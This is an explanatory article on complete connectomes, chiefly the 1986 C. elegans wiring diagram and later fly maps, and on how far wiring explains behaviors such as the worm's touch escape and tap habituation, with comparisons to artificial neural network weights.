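# Complete connectomes and how far wiring diagrams explain behavior

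## What a wiring diagram records and what it takes to explain a behavior

A connectome, or wiring diagram, is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system, or in a stated part of one, and the connections between them. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, has had one since 1986. The fruit fly larva has had one since 2023, and the adult fruit fly brain since 2024. The worm map was part of an ambitious plan to relate genes, nervous system and behavior. Jain and Lichtman (2026) write in *From Pixels to Minds* that a grand synthesis of the three has been elusive, even for an animal with so few neurons. This is also relevant to artificial neural networks, because the people who train them can read every connection strength exactly, and some people argue that this access is enough to make the networks understandable.

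### Neurons, synapses and circuits

A neuron is a cell that passes signals to other cells. Typically it collects signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own along a longer fibre, the axon. Byrne explains in *Introduction to Neurons and Neuronal Networks* that the inside of a resting neuron is about 60 millivolts below the outside, and that the neuron fires a spike if incoming signals raise this voltage to a threshold. A spike is a pulse that lasts a few milliseconds and runs the length of the axon at full size. A stronger stimulus produces more spikes per second but not larger ones.

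Most connections are chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a transmitter that crosses a very narrow gap and acts on receptors in the next neuron. Excitatory synapses push the receiving neuron towards its firing threshold and inhibitory synapses push it away, and this difference is called the sign of the connection. A single spike at one excitatory synapse is rarely enough to fire the receiving neuron, which may have contacts from as many as 10,000 others. Byrne compares neurons to adding machines because the receiving cell sums its excitation and inhibition over time and across its dendrites, and fires if the total reaches threshold.

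Neurons can also connect through gap junctions, pores that join the insides of two cells. Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick (2001), in *Electrical Synapses*, explain that current flows through the pores with almost no delay and usually in either direction. Gap junctions are a minority of connections, but every nervous system has them.

A circuit is a set of connected neurons that do some job. Sensory neurons respond to physical events such as light, touch or the stretch of a muscle. Motor neurons make muscles contract. Interneurons connect other neurons to each other. *Neural Circuits* (Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick, 2001) uses the knee-jerk reflex as its example, which involves all three types. A tap below the kneecap stretches the extensor muscle and makes its sensory neurons fire. They excite the motor neurons of the same muscle, which contracts and straightens the leg. They also excite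 interneurons that inhibit the motor neurons of the opposing flexor muscle, so that it does not resist.

### From a brain to a matrix

The finest branches of a fly's neurons are less than 200 nanometres thick, and the gap at a synapse measures 10 to 20 nanometres, according to *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*. Ordinary light microscopes cannot resolve such detail, so nearly all connectomes come from electron microscope images of dead brains. Zheng, Lauritzen and colleagues (2018), in *A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster*, soaked a fly's brain in heavy metals, which make the cell membranes visible to the electron beam. Such stains use osmium, uranium and lead, as in the zebrafish protocols of *Methods for Mapping Neuronal Activity to Synaptic Connectivity*. They set the fly's brain in resin and cut it with a diamond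 knife into 7,062 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. They took about 21 million images of the slices, 106 terabytes in all, and used software to stitch and align them into a single three-dimensional volume. Other groups photograph the top face of an uncut block, shave off a thin layer and photograph the new face.

Turning the imaged volume into a map means following each fibre from slice to slice and deciding which pieces of membrane belong to the same cell. Image-recognition networks now do the first pass, but they still make mistakes, such as cutting a cell body off from its own axon or fusing two neurons into one. People have to find and correct these errors, a job known as proofreading. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, estimate that proofreading the brain imaged by Zheng's group took about 33 person-years. For the brain and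 nerve cord of a male fly, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* gives 44 person-years, spread over 29 experts. Software trained on past corrections has begun to take over some of the work, and *Autoproof* (2025) reports automatic repairs on the male fly equivalent to about four person-years of proofreading. Even so, costs have fallen steeply. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map and roughly $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish.

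What comes out at the end can be small. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* describes 26 trillion voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of image data that shrank to a 26-megabyte list of connections. The usual form for such a list is a matrix, a square table with one row and one column for every neuron. As Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, sets it out, the entry A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. With invented counts, and one neuron of each kind, the knee-jerk circuit looks like this:

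| To (i) ↓ / From (j) → | Sensory | Interneuron | Extensor motor | Flexor motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interneuron | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extensor motor | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flexor motor | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The table shows which neurons contact which, including that signals from the muscle can reach the flexor's motor neuron only through the interneuron. But the same table would fit a reflex in which the interneuron excites the flexor's motor neuron, so that both muscles contract and the leg locks. To rule that out, the 10 has to become −10 to mark the connection as inhibitory. Electron micrographs do not show the sign directly, so Dorkenwald and colleagues used software to predict each neuron's transmitter from the images, then assumed that acetylcholine excites while GABA and glutamate inhibit.

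Real matrices are mostly zeros. Dorkenwald and colleagues count 139,255 neurons and about 2.7 million connections, so roughly one entry in 7,000 is nonzero. They counted a connection only if it had at least five synapses, because isolated contacts are often detection errors. Fewer than half of the receiving sites that the software found could be attached to a proofread neuron. Gap junctions are missing because the images were too coarse to show them. The map can fairly be called complete because it accounts for every neuron, but it does not include every contact.

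Other gaps would remain even with perfect images. A synapse count is only a proxy for the strength of a connection. Mineault writes that a simulation would still need to include how much current each synapse passes, with what delay, and how each neuron responds to the current it receives. Jain and Lichtman add neuromodulators to the list, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that can reconfigure a whole circuit without visibly changing its structure.

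### Artificial networks

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from units loosely modelled on neurons. Each unit takes a numerical value, its activation, computed from the activations of the units that feed it:

a_i = f(Σ_j W_ij a_j + b_i)

W_ij is the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i, positive if it excites and negative if it inhibits. The constant b_i shifts unit i's threshold, and f is a simple fixed function, often one that sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Training adjusts the weights and constants over many examples until the network's outputs are good. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. W has the same layout as the connectome matrix, but its entries are the connection strengths themselves.

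### Describing, predicting, controlling, explaining

Byrne uses a small circuit from the retina, with every connection strength known, to show what follows from those strengths and what does not. Each light-sensitive cell in a row excites the neuron behind it with a strength of +1 and inhibits that neuron's two neighbors with a strength of −0.2. Light of intensity 5 falls on the left half of the row and light of intensity 10 on the right half. A neuron deep in the bright half fires at 10 − 2 − 2 = 6 spikes per second. The last neuron before the border has one dim neighbor, so it fires at 10 − 2 − 1 = 7. The same arithmetic gives 3 deep in the dim half and 2 at its edge, so the circuit exaggerates the contrast at the border.

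A complete description of this circuit is a list of cells and connection strengths, and nothing in it includes borders. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, make the same point about larger, trained networks. Researchers have every weight and elementary operation of an image classifier, yet still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing at the weights. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likewise says that a language model written out in full as one mathematical function would, on its own, explain nothing about what the model does in a particular context.

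Prediction means getting the 7 right before measuring it. The list makes that possible, but so does a formula fitted to enough recordings of light patterns and responses, without the list. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the danger of the second approach with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model might imitate the writer very well but make up a childhood memory when asked about one the diary never mentions. They call this kind of model a simulation and reserve "emulation" for a model that produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the original.

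Control is the ability to bring about a chosen change. For example, setting the −0.2 to zero removes the exaggerated border. Control, too, can come without much insight, since engineers can change what a network does by training it further, without needing to know which weights will end up doing what.

The retinal circuit can be explained in one sentence. Each neuron passes on its own input minus a fifth of each neighbor's, so uniform light comes out dimmer and steps in brightness come out steeper. This holds whether the circuit has ten cells or ten million. The explanation identifies inhibition between neighbors as the part that matters, and it predicts the results of experiments that Byrne does not describe. For example, if every neuron loses the inhibition from its left neighbor, the bright side of the border should lose its extra-bright edge, with every neuron there at 8, while the dark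 side should keep its extra-dark edge, at 3 compared with 4 elsewhere on that side.

This suggests a working test. An account explains a behavior if it is compact enough for a person to grasp and use, identifies which parts matter to the behavior, and correctly predicts what will happen with new inputs and under new interventions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) holds that good explanation depends on the needs of its audience and helps most when it allows accurate prediction in new circumstances. Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, insist on interventions because showing that one neuron drives another generally requires stimulating the first and recording the second. For a single artificial unit, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) calls for a description in words that tells a reader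 which inputs will activate the unit strongly. An account can meet the test to a greater or lesser degree, and it can pass for one behavior of a system but fail for another.

Trained networks do sometimes yield compact accounts that name the parts that matter. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes how Gonçalves and Welchman trained a network to judge depth from pairs of images, one for each eye, which required matching points between the two images. They traced the strength and sign of the network's weights and found that it mostly used negative weights to suppress false matches, where one might have expected positive weights that pick out true ones.

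The disputed requirement is compactness. Jain and Lichtman would redefine understanding a circuit as being able to simulate its activity, predict the effects of silencing neurons or cutting connections, and generate realistic synthetic connectomes. They doubt that simple models a person can work out by hand will explain evolved systems. Meeting their standard for a brain would be difficult and a great achievement. But anyone with an artificial network's weights can run it on any input, delete any unit and run it again, so, oddly, copying the file would be enough to meet the first two benchmarks. Haspel and colleagues also want a full simulation of the worm, but they treat it as a platform for experiments that can then be used to build an explanation. That seems the better approach, which is why the test still requires compactness.

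There may be no compact account. Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe, where three rules cover all 255,168 possible games and guarantee at least a draw, with Go, for which nobody has found a short set of rules that plays perfectly. Much of what a capable system has learned consists of particular facts about the world (their example is what adults know about balloons), which can't be reduced to a short description. They suspect the same is true of brains, and advise neuroscientists to study how brains learn and develop instead. They leave open whether someone will eventually find the right intermediate language for describing trained networks.

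When a complete map fails to explain a behavior, there are two possible reasons. One is that information was missing. Haspel and colleagues take this view of the worm. They argue that connectivity is insufficient without the strength and timing of the connections and the properties of the neurons, and they propose measuring how every neuron's output depends on its inputs. The other is that complete information is not yet an explanation, so the difficulty would have remained even with every number filled in. Konrad Kording is an author of both papers, which is consistent because both reasons can apply to the same animal. But they have very different consequences for artificial networks, where researchers can read every weight. Those researchers have already avoided the problem if it was only missing information, but otherwise they still face the harder part of it. Telling the two apart requires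 cases in which researchers supplied the missing measurements, and systems in which nothing was missing to begin with.

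## Mapping the worm's nervous system, 1963 to 1986

### Brenner's plan

The worm's wiring diagram began as part of a genetics project. Sydney Brenner was a molecular biologist in Cambridge, and by late 1962 he and his colleague Francis Crick believed their field had solved most of its classical problems. Hobert Lab's *Worm History* reprints the letter Brenner wrote on 5 June 1963 to Max Perutz, the head of their laboratory, proposing a move into development and the nervous system. He wrote that nobody could define the basic steps of the processes involved in either. Geneticists had done this for heredity by tracing complicated traits such as eye color to single genes, each responsible for one enzyme. They had also worked on very simple organisms, such as the viruses that infect bacteria. Brenner wanted the same advantages in the new fields.

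Brenner had no worm in mind when he wrote the letter. In it he mentions taming some small animal to study development, and suggests insects for the nervous system as an even longer-term project. By October 1963 the laboratory had named a nematode, *Caenorhabditis briggsae*, in its proposal to the Medical Research Council, and Brenner later switched to its relative *C. elegans*. The animal had only about a thousand cells, matured in three and a half days and could fertilize itself. Ankeny (2001) writes that biologists first chose the worm for research on the nervous system, but in the October proposal the laboratory presents it as an animal for studying how cells develop.

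Emmons (2015) writes in *The beginning of connectomics* that Brenner wanted an animal with convenient genetics and some interesting behavior, but that his search was unusual in also requiring a nervous system that people could describe completely, down to the synapse. The fruit fly seemed to have far too many neurons. Nichol Thomson, an electron microscopist, sliced and photographed one small invertebrate after another for Brenner. *C. elegans* nearly failed the test because the first specimen was a dauer larva, a form that survives harsh conditions inside an impenetrable cuticle, and its images were poor. Brenner asked for a second attempt, and an adult worm gave clear images.

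In an interview recorded by Web of Stories, Brenner said he wanted to use the diagram to find all the genes that determine the wiring and work out what each one does. He also wanted to check whether animals with the same genes have the same wiring. His method, as he described it in 1973, was to isolate mutants that behave abnormally "and see what changes have been produced in the nervous system". Emmons explains that knowing the structure would let biologists study separately how genes build the wiring and how the wiring produces behavior.

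Brenner did not expect either half to be easy, and warned in the same article that behavior "is very remote from the elementary actions of genes". But he cared a great deal about completeness. With a partial map, a sceptic can always explain away a result by supposing an undiscovered connection. Brenner's answer, according to Emmons, was "There are no other wires, we know *all* the wires!"

### Tracing 8,000 photographs

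Brenner hired John White, a new physics graduate, in 1969 to automate the tracing with a computer. The machine filled a room and had 64 kilobytes of memory. White got a system running and wrote his doctoral thesis about it, but it never worked well enough to trace a whole worm. He and Eileen Southgate, a technician, did most of the work by hand.

White, Southgate and colleagues (1986) describe their procedure in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*. They stained each worm, cut it in half, embedded the halves in resin and cut them crosswise into slices about 50 nanometres thick. Most of the neurons lie in the head, where their fibres form the nerve ring, a dense band around the throat that is the closest thing the worm has to a brain. The group photographed every slice there and usually every third slice where the fibres ran in simple bundles, which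 produced about 8,000 prints.

They labelled the cross-section of every fibre on each print with a fine drafting pen, then carried the labels to the next print. If two labelled fibres merged, they were branches of one neuron, so one set of labels had to be removed. They then followed each fibre through the stack again and listed its synapses. Each synapse should have been listed twice, once for each of the two cells it connected, so they rechecked any that appeared only once.

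The most common mistake was to swap two labels in a long, featureless bundle of fibres. A swap usually produced something improbable, such as a fibre with two cell bodies or none. Because much of the nervous system is symmetrical, the researchers could also compare the left side with the right. These checks seem to have worked well. In the 1990s, fluorescent proteins made the shapes of neurons visible in living worms, and Emmons reports that comparing these shapes with the original tracings revealed a single tracing error. This is good evidence that the paths of the fibres were traced correctly, but it does not test the synapse counts.

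White and colleagues assembled the diagram from five overlapping series of slices, each from a different worm. Most of the worms were hermaphrodites, which make both eggs and sperm.

| Series | Animal | Use |
|---|---|---|
| N2T | Adult hermaphrodite | Sense organs at the tip of the head |
| N2U | Adult hermaphrodite | Nerve ring and front part of the nerve cords |
| N2Y | Adult male | The stretch of body between N2U and JSE |
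| JSE | Adult hermaphrodite | Tail and rear part of the nerve cords |
| JSH | Larva in its last stage | A second nerve ring, to check the one from N2U |

They joined the pieces by recognizing the same neuron in two animals where the series overlapped, which was possible because fibres keep very regular positions from worm to worm. The neurons of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, came from a separate reconstruction that Donna Albertson and Thomson had published in 1976. In August 1984, 15 years after White started, the Royal Society received the manuscript in notebooks labelled "The mind of a worm". The manuscript was 450 pages long, 350 over the limit, and the society had to find extra money before printing it in 1986.

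### What people could read from it at once

The diagram contains 302 neurons, about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 neuromuscular junctions, the contacts through which neurons drive muscles. White and colleagues sorted the neurons by shape and connections into 118 classes, each with one to 13 members. They point out that the mammalian cerebellum has more than ten billion neurons but only five classes. An account of one cell may therefore apply to billions of others in the cerebellum but only two or three in the worm, which may limit how compact an explanation of the worm can be.

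About a third of the neuron classes are sensory and about half are interneurons. The cells were too small to record from, so White and colleagues mostly had to infer these roles from anatomy, such as a nerve ending that opens to the outside. Signals generally run from sensory neurons through interneurons to motor neurons. Many of the chemical sensors in the head converge on four classes of interneuron. Five other classes, among the largest neurons in the animal, contact the motor neurons that run along the body. There are exceptions to this order, since sensory neurons also contact each other and some of them drive muscles directly.

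In some places the wiring suggested what neurons did. A crawling worm bends by contracting the muscles on one side of its body while those on the opposite side relax. Two classes of motor neuron, VD and DD, receive input where other motor neurons contact the muscles on one side, and they contact the muscles on the other side. White and colleagues proposed that they inhibit the far side whenever the near side contracts. The images could not show that these synapses were inhibitory. Support for that came from *Ascaris*, a much larger worm with matching neurons that physiologists could record from. The group also had a mutant in which VD and DD were disorganized and the other motor neurons were mostly normal. When tapped on the head, it shortened instead of backing away, contracting both sides at once, as expected if VD and DD normally inhibit the opposite side.

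Brenner had hoped for this kind of explanation, and it passes the test from the previous section reasonably well. It is short, identifies the neurons that matter, and predicts what happens when they fail. But researchers had to use evidence from another species to tell which synapses excite and which inhibit, and they needed a mutant to confirm the explanation. White's colleagues traced the worm's response to light touch in a similar way, by killing neurons with a laser.

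The nerve ring, which controls most of the worm's behavior, was much harder to interpret. Emmons writes that no clear circuits were apparent there because the neurons are so heavily cross-connected that a signal could get from almost any neuron to any other in a few steps. In *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2009) measured these routes on a revised version of the map that came out in a journal in 2011. They found that a typical route from a sensory neuron to a motor neuron crosses two or three synapses. Among the 237 neurons that can all reach one another through chemical synapses, the shortest route between two neurons averages 3.48 steps.

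The routes are so short because each neuron sends chemical synapses to 7.86 others on average. If none of the targets overlapped, two steps would reach about 62 neurons and three steps about 490, more than the worm has. A random network whose neurons have the same numbers of partners would have an average route of 2.91 steps, slightly shorter than the worm's. About one in 35 possible connections exists in the worm, compared with roughly one in 7,000 in the adult fly map, which leaves out the weakest connections.

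If wiring is so dense that most sensory neurons can reach most motor neurons in a few steps, the diagram rules out very few explanations of any particular behavior, and researchers need other evidence to choose among them. Nearly four decades after the map was published, Emmons (2024) wrote in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* that the circuits behind behavior were still incompletely known and the functions of many neurons were unknown.

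### What "complete" meant

White and colleagues accounted for every neuron but claimed only to describe "most of the morphologically identifiable synaptic connections in a typical animal". They had never reconstructed the rear midbody of a hermaphrodite, so they used a male for that region. An appendix lists neurons whose identity remained in doubt. For example, two fibres named DVB and DVC twist around each other, and the group could not be sure which belonged to which cell body.

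The largest gap was in the nerve cord along the belly. Its motor neurons come in repeating series, and the 1986 paper printed one typical member of each class plus any unusual ones. Other researchers then built whole-worm diagrams by assuming that the typical neurons represented the rest, an assumption Varshney and colleagues call unjustified. Connection details were missing for 58 motor neurons. Varshney's group recovered most of these details from the original images and handwritten notes, and took new photographs of Thomson's old slices to cover the back of the midbody. They also corrected the records of 561 synapses that had been listed for one neuron but not for its partner.

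The revised diagram has 6,393 chemical synapses, 890 gap junctions and 1,410 neuromuscular junctions. It covers 279 neurons, omitting the 20 in the pharynx and three others that make no synapses with other neurons. The group added or updated more than 3,000 contacts, over a third of the total. They estimated that the map was still only about 90% complete, with about 5% of chemical synapses missing and probably many gap junctions, which are hard to see in images made this way. So for its first 25 years, the map recorded the worm's cells very well but their connections less reliably. Failed attempts to simulate the whole worm in that period therefore used an inaccurate connection matrix, in addition to any other problems they had.

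Cook, Jarrell and colleagues published maps of both sexes in 2019, in *Whole-animal connectomes of both Caenorhabditis elegans sexes*. They used new images of a male's head, annotated the old hermaphrodite prints again, and recorded the muscles and other organs that the neurons act on. The Transmitter's *New maps of neuronal connections reveal roundworms wiring* gives 302 neurons for the hermaphrodite and 385 for the male, with 294 in common. The researchers estimated the strength of each connection from the size of its synapses as well as their number. The maps are still composites, because none of the image series covers an entire animal. The researchers filled the remaining gaps by extending the pattern of the repeating regions. According to The Transmitter, they call the maps a "conceptualization".

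### How much the wiring varies

A composite makes sense only if worms are wired alike, and in most respects they are. Varshney and colleagues reported that connections were more than 75% reproducible from animal to animal. White and colleagues found that the synapses present in some worms but not others were mostly small and isolated, and thought them unimportant.

Some differences were larger. In one of their worms, a motor neuron lacked the branch that carries all its contacts with muscle, although its twin on the other side and the same neuron in another worm both had one. They took this for a mistake in development and suggested that such mistakes might make genetically identical worms behave differently. In a note on WormAtlas' *Neuronal Wiring* page, Richard Durbin, who put the data into electronic form, warns against attributing the differences between the two nerve rings to age or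 sex. He says that random differences between animals are likely to be just as large, and that even the two sides of one worm differ significantly. The Transmitter reports that sex accounts for only 10 to 30 percent of the differences in synaptic strength between the 2019 maps, so most must come from individual variation, measurement error or both.

The best evidence comes from Witvliet, Mulcahy, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*. They reconstructed the brains of eight worms, six larvae of various ages and two adults. All eight were genetically identical, so the study also bears on Brenner's question of whether the same genes give the same wiring. The overall geometry of the brain stayed the same from birth to adulthood, but the chemical synapses changed substantially. Some changes occurred consistently as the worms aged.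 Sensory and motor pathways were remodelled while the central decision-making circuitry remained stable, and signals ran increasingly in one direction, from input to output. Other differences were particular to individual worms. The genes therefore determine the layout and much of the wiring, but not every connection. A model built on the standard diagram represents an average worm and includes some connections that any real worm would lack.

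### What the mapmakers claimed

White and colleagues named two basic questions in neurobiology: how neurons organize themselves into networks and how those networks function. They wrote that knowing the structure "does not in itself provide any answers to these questions". It did provide a framework for asking more specific ones. They had made a similar point about the mechanisms behind the wiring in *Factors That Determine Connectivity in the Nervous System of Caenorhabditis elegans*, three years before the full map appeared. They admitted to an "almost irresistible desire to speculate" about what the circuits do, but mostly held back until there were experiments to accompany their speculations. Ankeny defends this kind of work, arguing that the early description of the worm was an essential basis for later experiments and explanations.

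The reception outside the worm field was cool. White felt that his talk at a 1983 symposium "went down like a lead balloon". According to Emmons, most neuroscientists then expected to understand nervous systems through the electrical properties of neurons and how synapses change with learning, neither of which the diagram showed.

White and colleagues wrote at the start of their paper that a nervous system's function depends largely on the characteristics of its neurons as well as on their connections, and they had mapped only the connections. They also warned that many synapses face two or three cells, so it was unclear which cells receive the signal, and that some chemical signals act at a distance and leave no visible contact. Their example was egg-laying, which requires a pair of neurons named HSN to work normally, yet they found hardly any synapses onto these cells. They suggested that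 either HSN senses something itself or the signal to lay arrives by a route that the diagram does not include.

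## Working out worm circuits with the map, 1985 to 2017

### Escape from a light touch

The first behavior that biologists explained with the map was the worm's escape from a light touch. A worm stroked near the head with a fine hair crawls backwards, and one stroked near the tail crawls forwards faster. Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues (1985), in *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans*, traced the neurons behind both responses. Four of them had helped make the map, so the group could use it a year before it was published.

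Chalfie and Sulston had already collected mutants that crawled normally but ignored a light touch, and many of these had defects in the same six touch-sensing neurons, each with a long fibre running along the body. Two of the proteins that turn force into electrical current in these cells, MEC-4 and MEC-10, are named after such mutants. Three of the neurons, the ALM pair and AVM, sense touch in the front half of the worm, and the PLM pair senses it in the rear. The sixth, PVM, also responds to touch, but according to *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans* it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the escape.

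The map then supplied the candidates. It showed which neurons the touch cells contact and which of those lead on to motor neurons, and this gave the group five pairs of interneurons and 69 motor neurons to consider. To find out which ones mattered, they killed the precursors of chosen cells with a laser, let the worms develop without those cells, and then touched them. The main routes came out as follows:

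| | Touch near the head | Touch near the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Touch neurons | ALM, AVM | PLM |
| Interneurons | AVD, AVA | PVC, AVB |
| Motor neurons | VA, DA | VB, DB |
| Movement | Backwards | Forwards |

Towlson and Barabási (2020), in *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*, point out that worms that had lost both AVA and AVD could not move backwards, while worms that had lost only one of the two still could. Killing one neuron class at a time would therefore have missed part of the circuit. Towlson and Barabási count two pathways for head touch and one for tail touch.

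This account does well on the test from the first section. It fits in a small table, identifies the neurons that matter, and predicts which worms will fail to escape which kinds of touch. It has also lasted. *Interlocked transcription factor feedback loops maintain and restore touch sensation* describes PVC's role in tail touch as firmly established by killing the cell, switching it on or off with light, and recording its activity with calcium imaging.

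### Why reading the map was not enough

The wiring greatly narrowed the search, but it would not have given the answer by itself. The PLM neurons make 31 synapses onto 11 classes of neuron, and only one of those classes, PVC, is essential for the escape. Four of the 31 synapses, two gap junctions and two chemical synapses, connect PLM to PVC. The average is 2.8 per class, so PVC hardly stands out by synapse count. Synapse counts are even less helpful in the head, where the touch neurons make 58 synapses and only two, both gap junctions, form the essential link to AVD. Overall, 6 of the 89 synapses, or about 7%, carry the essential signal.

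Someone with only the map would also have had to decide how many of the targets matter. Eleven classes can form 2,047 combinations of one or more essential targets, and the wiring is compatible with many of them. Biologists found a similar mismatch between the number of synapses and their importance in every worm circuit they had worked out by 2013. Most of their early guesses about how signals flow through the diagram were wrong.

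Some of the mismatch probably arises because synapse counts are a poor guide to connection strength. In addition, the essential contacts in the head are gap junctions, which the 1986 map recorded less reliably than chemical synapses. Some of the mismatch also comes from the experiments, which tested whether the worm could still escape after a cell was killed. PLM's other 27 synapses may adjust the escape or serve a different behavior, and this test would not detect either role.

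So the map was most useful for narrowing down which neurons to test. Without it, the group would have had to test over a hundred classes of neuron, alone and in combination, instead of a handful.

### The tap response

The same neurons also produce a more complicated response, to a tap on the side of the worm's dish. The vibration stimulates the touch neurons in both the head and tail, which signal the worm to move backward and forward at once. Adults usually back up. *Mechanisms of plasticity in a Caenorhabditis elegans mechanosensory circuit* (Bozorgmehr, Ardiel and colleagues, 2013) reviews two decades of work on this response from Catharine Rankin's laboratory. In 1995 Stephen Wicks and Rankin used a laser to confirm that the response depends on five touch neurons and the four pairs of interneurons in the table above. They also proposed that two other classes of neurons, DVA and PVD,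 help to combine the signals from the head and tail.

Adult worms may usually back up after a tap because they have more touch neurons at the front than at the back. AVM develops only after the worm hatches, so a young larva has two touch neurons at each end, and it moves forwards and backwards equally often after a tap. Once AVM has joined the circuit, there are three at the front and two at the back, and more than 85% of responses are reversals. If the share of reversals matched the share of touch neurons at the front, it would be 60%, so the circuit must amplify the imbalance somehow, or AVM must have more influence than the others. Other parts of the nervous system also change as a worm grows, so comparing larvae with adults gives weaker evidence than killing AVM in an adult would.

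Wicks and Rankin used the map to study habituation, the gradual decline in a response when a harmless stimulus is repeated. Worms tapped dozens of times back up less and less. The change could have been in the touch neurons, the interneurons, or the synapses between them. The wiring and earlier experiments that killed neurons showed that spontaneous reversals and the escape from heat use the same interneurons as the tap response. If the interneurons had changed, those behaviors should have weakened too. They did not, so Wicks and Rankin concluded that the change was in the touch neurons or in their synapses onto the interneurons.

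In a separate experiment, they killed the touch neurons at one end and measured how the response from the other end changed. Reversals, driven by the head neurons, faded gradually. Accelerations, driven by the tail neurons, first grew stronger and then faded a little. When they subtracted the second curve from the first, the result closely matched the decline in intact worms. This is about as good as explanations in this field get, because measurements of the two halves of a circuit reproduced the behavior of the whole without requiring the strength of any synapse.

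### Inferring the signs from behavior

A simulation does need the strengths, and it needs the signs as well. Wicks, Roehrig and Rankin built one for the tap circuit in 1996. Their model has an equation for the voltage of each neuron, and Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, use one of the same general kind for 279 neurons. Leaving out random noise, it is:

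C dV_i/dt = −g_l(V_i − V_0) − g_e Σ_j G_ij(V_i − V_j) − g_c Σ_j S_ij s_j(V_i − E_j) + I_i

V_i is the voltage of neuron i and C is its capacitance, which determines how fast the voltage can change. The first term on the right is a leak that pulls the voltage back to a resting value, V_0. The second is the current through gap junctions, which pulls connected neurons towards the same voltage. The third is the current through chemical synapses, where s_j measures how active the synapses from neuron j are. I_i is the stimulus. A synapse from neuron j excites the receiving neuron if E_j is above that neuron's voltage and inhibits it if E_j is below.

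The connectome supplies only G_ij and S_ij, the numbers of gap junctions and synapses. Modellers have to measure, assume or fit everything else. *Model Checking Tap Withdrawal in C. Elegans* (2015) kept the wiring and signs of the 1996 tap-response model fixed and searched for ranges of the other parameters that would produce each possible outcome. Changing parameters such as the leak or the gap-junction conductance could turn a reversal into an acceleration or into no response. All three outcomes were possible in the intact circuit and in each of four versions with neurons removed.

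Could behavior reveal the signs? Rakowski, Srinivasan and colleagues (2013), in *Synaptic polarity of the interneuron circuit controlling C. elegans locomotion*, made the most systematic attempt. They studied seven classes of neuron: the four pairs of interneurons from the touch circuit, another pair called AVE, the sensory neuron ASH, and DVA. They killed these in 17 different combinations and timed how long the worms moved forwards and backwards. Some of the results for single classes, with the mean length of a movement in seconds, were:

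| Class killed | Usual label | Forwards | Backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 8.98 | 2.80 |
| AVA | Backward | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| AVD | Backward | 4.23 | 3.12 |
| AVB | Forward | 2.26 | 2.14 |
| PVC | Forward | 12.0 | 1.89 |

These results fit poorly with the labels from the touch experiments. Killing AVA, a "backward" neuron, cut forward movement by more than 90%. Forward movement appeared to increase after the killing of PVC, a "forward" neuron that worms need to escape a touch on the tail, but the increase is less than two standard errors and could be chance. The AVD figure comes from only four worms. The effect of AVA, however, is far too large to dismiss. Rakowski and colleagues suggest that the interneurons set the direction collectively, with no single neuron controlling it.

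They then simulated the circuit. Each of the seven classes could be excitatory or inhibitory, which gives 128 combinations. Six of the classes could also receive a weak or strong input from elsewhere in the worm, which gives 64 patterns of input and 8,192 versions of the circuit altogether. For each version, they removed the same neurons as in the experiments and compared the simulated share of time spent moving forwards with the measured share. The best version had all seven classes inhibitory, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the data.

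This is a decent fit, but it does not settle which neurons excite and which inhibit. A version in which AVB excites fit almost as well, with an error of 0.365 compared with 0.363. When the group assumed a stronger input, the best-fitting version had AVB, AVD and PVC all excite. Despite these changes, circuits dominated by inhibition still fit better than circuits dominated by excitation.

Another reason to doubt the simulation is that ASH was inhibitory in all of the best-fitting versions. *A Novel and Functionally Diverse Class of Acetylcholine-Gated Ion Channels*, which predicts signs from the receptors that each neuron makes, has ASH exciting AVA, in agreement with earlier experiments on that connection. The simulation gave each neuron one sign for all of its targets, but a real neuron can excite some targets and inhibit others. The receptor method also makes a puzzling prediction, that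 AVD inhibits AVA, although the two seem to work together when a worm backs up. The paper raises the possibility that some connections both excite and inhibit. Sar and colleagues write that direct electrical evidence for the signs of synapses between neurons is still lacking, forty years after the map.

### Food, odors and the inside of the worm

Biologists used the same combination of map and laser on many other behaviors. Smell circuits were harder to work out than touch circuits because many of the chemical sensors in the head converge on the same four classes of interneuron, as White's group had noticed. In 2005 Jesse Gray, Joseph Hill and Cornelia Bargmann studied what worms do after losing their food. At first the worms search the immediate area, with many reversals and sharp turns, and over the next half hour they turn less and travel farther. By killing neurons one class at a time,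 the researchers found that the odor-sensing neuron AWC and the interneuron AIB promote the turns of the local search, while the interneuron AIY suppresses them later.

The map shows that AWC has synapses onto both AIB and AIY, but not why the two should have opposite effects. Bargmann's group found the reason in 2007. AWC becomes active when an odor disappears and releases glutamate onto both neurons, which excites AIB and inhibits AIY because they have different receptors. Losing an odor therefore switches on AIB, which promotes turning, and switches off AIY, which prevents it. This explanation rests on the wiring, but the decisive facts were AWC's activity and the identity of the two receptors, which electron micrographs don't show.

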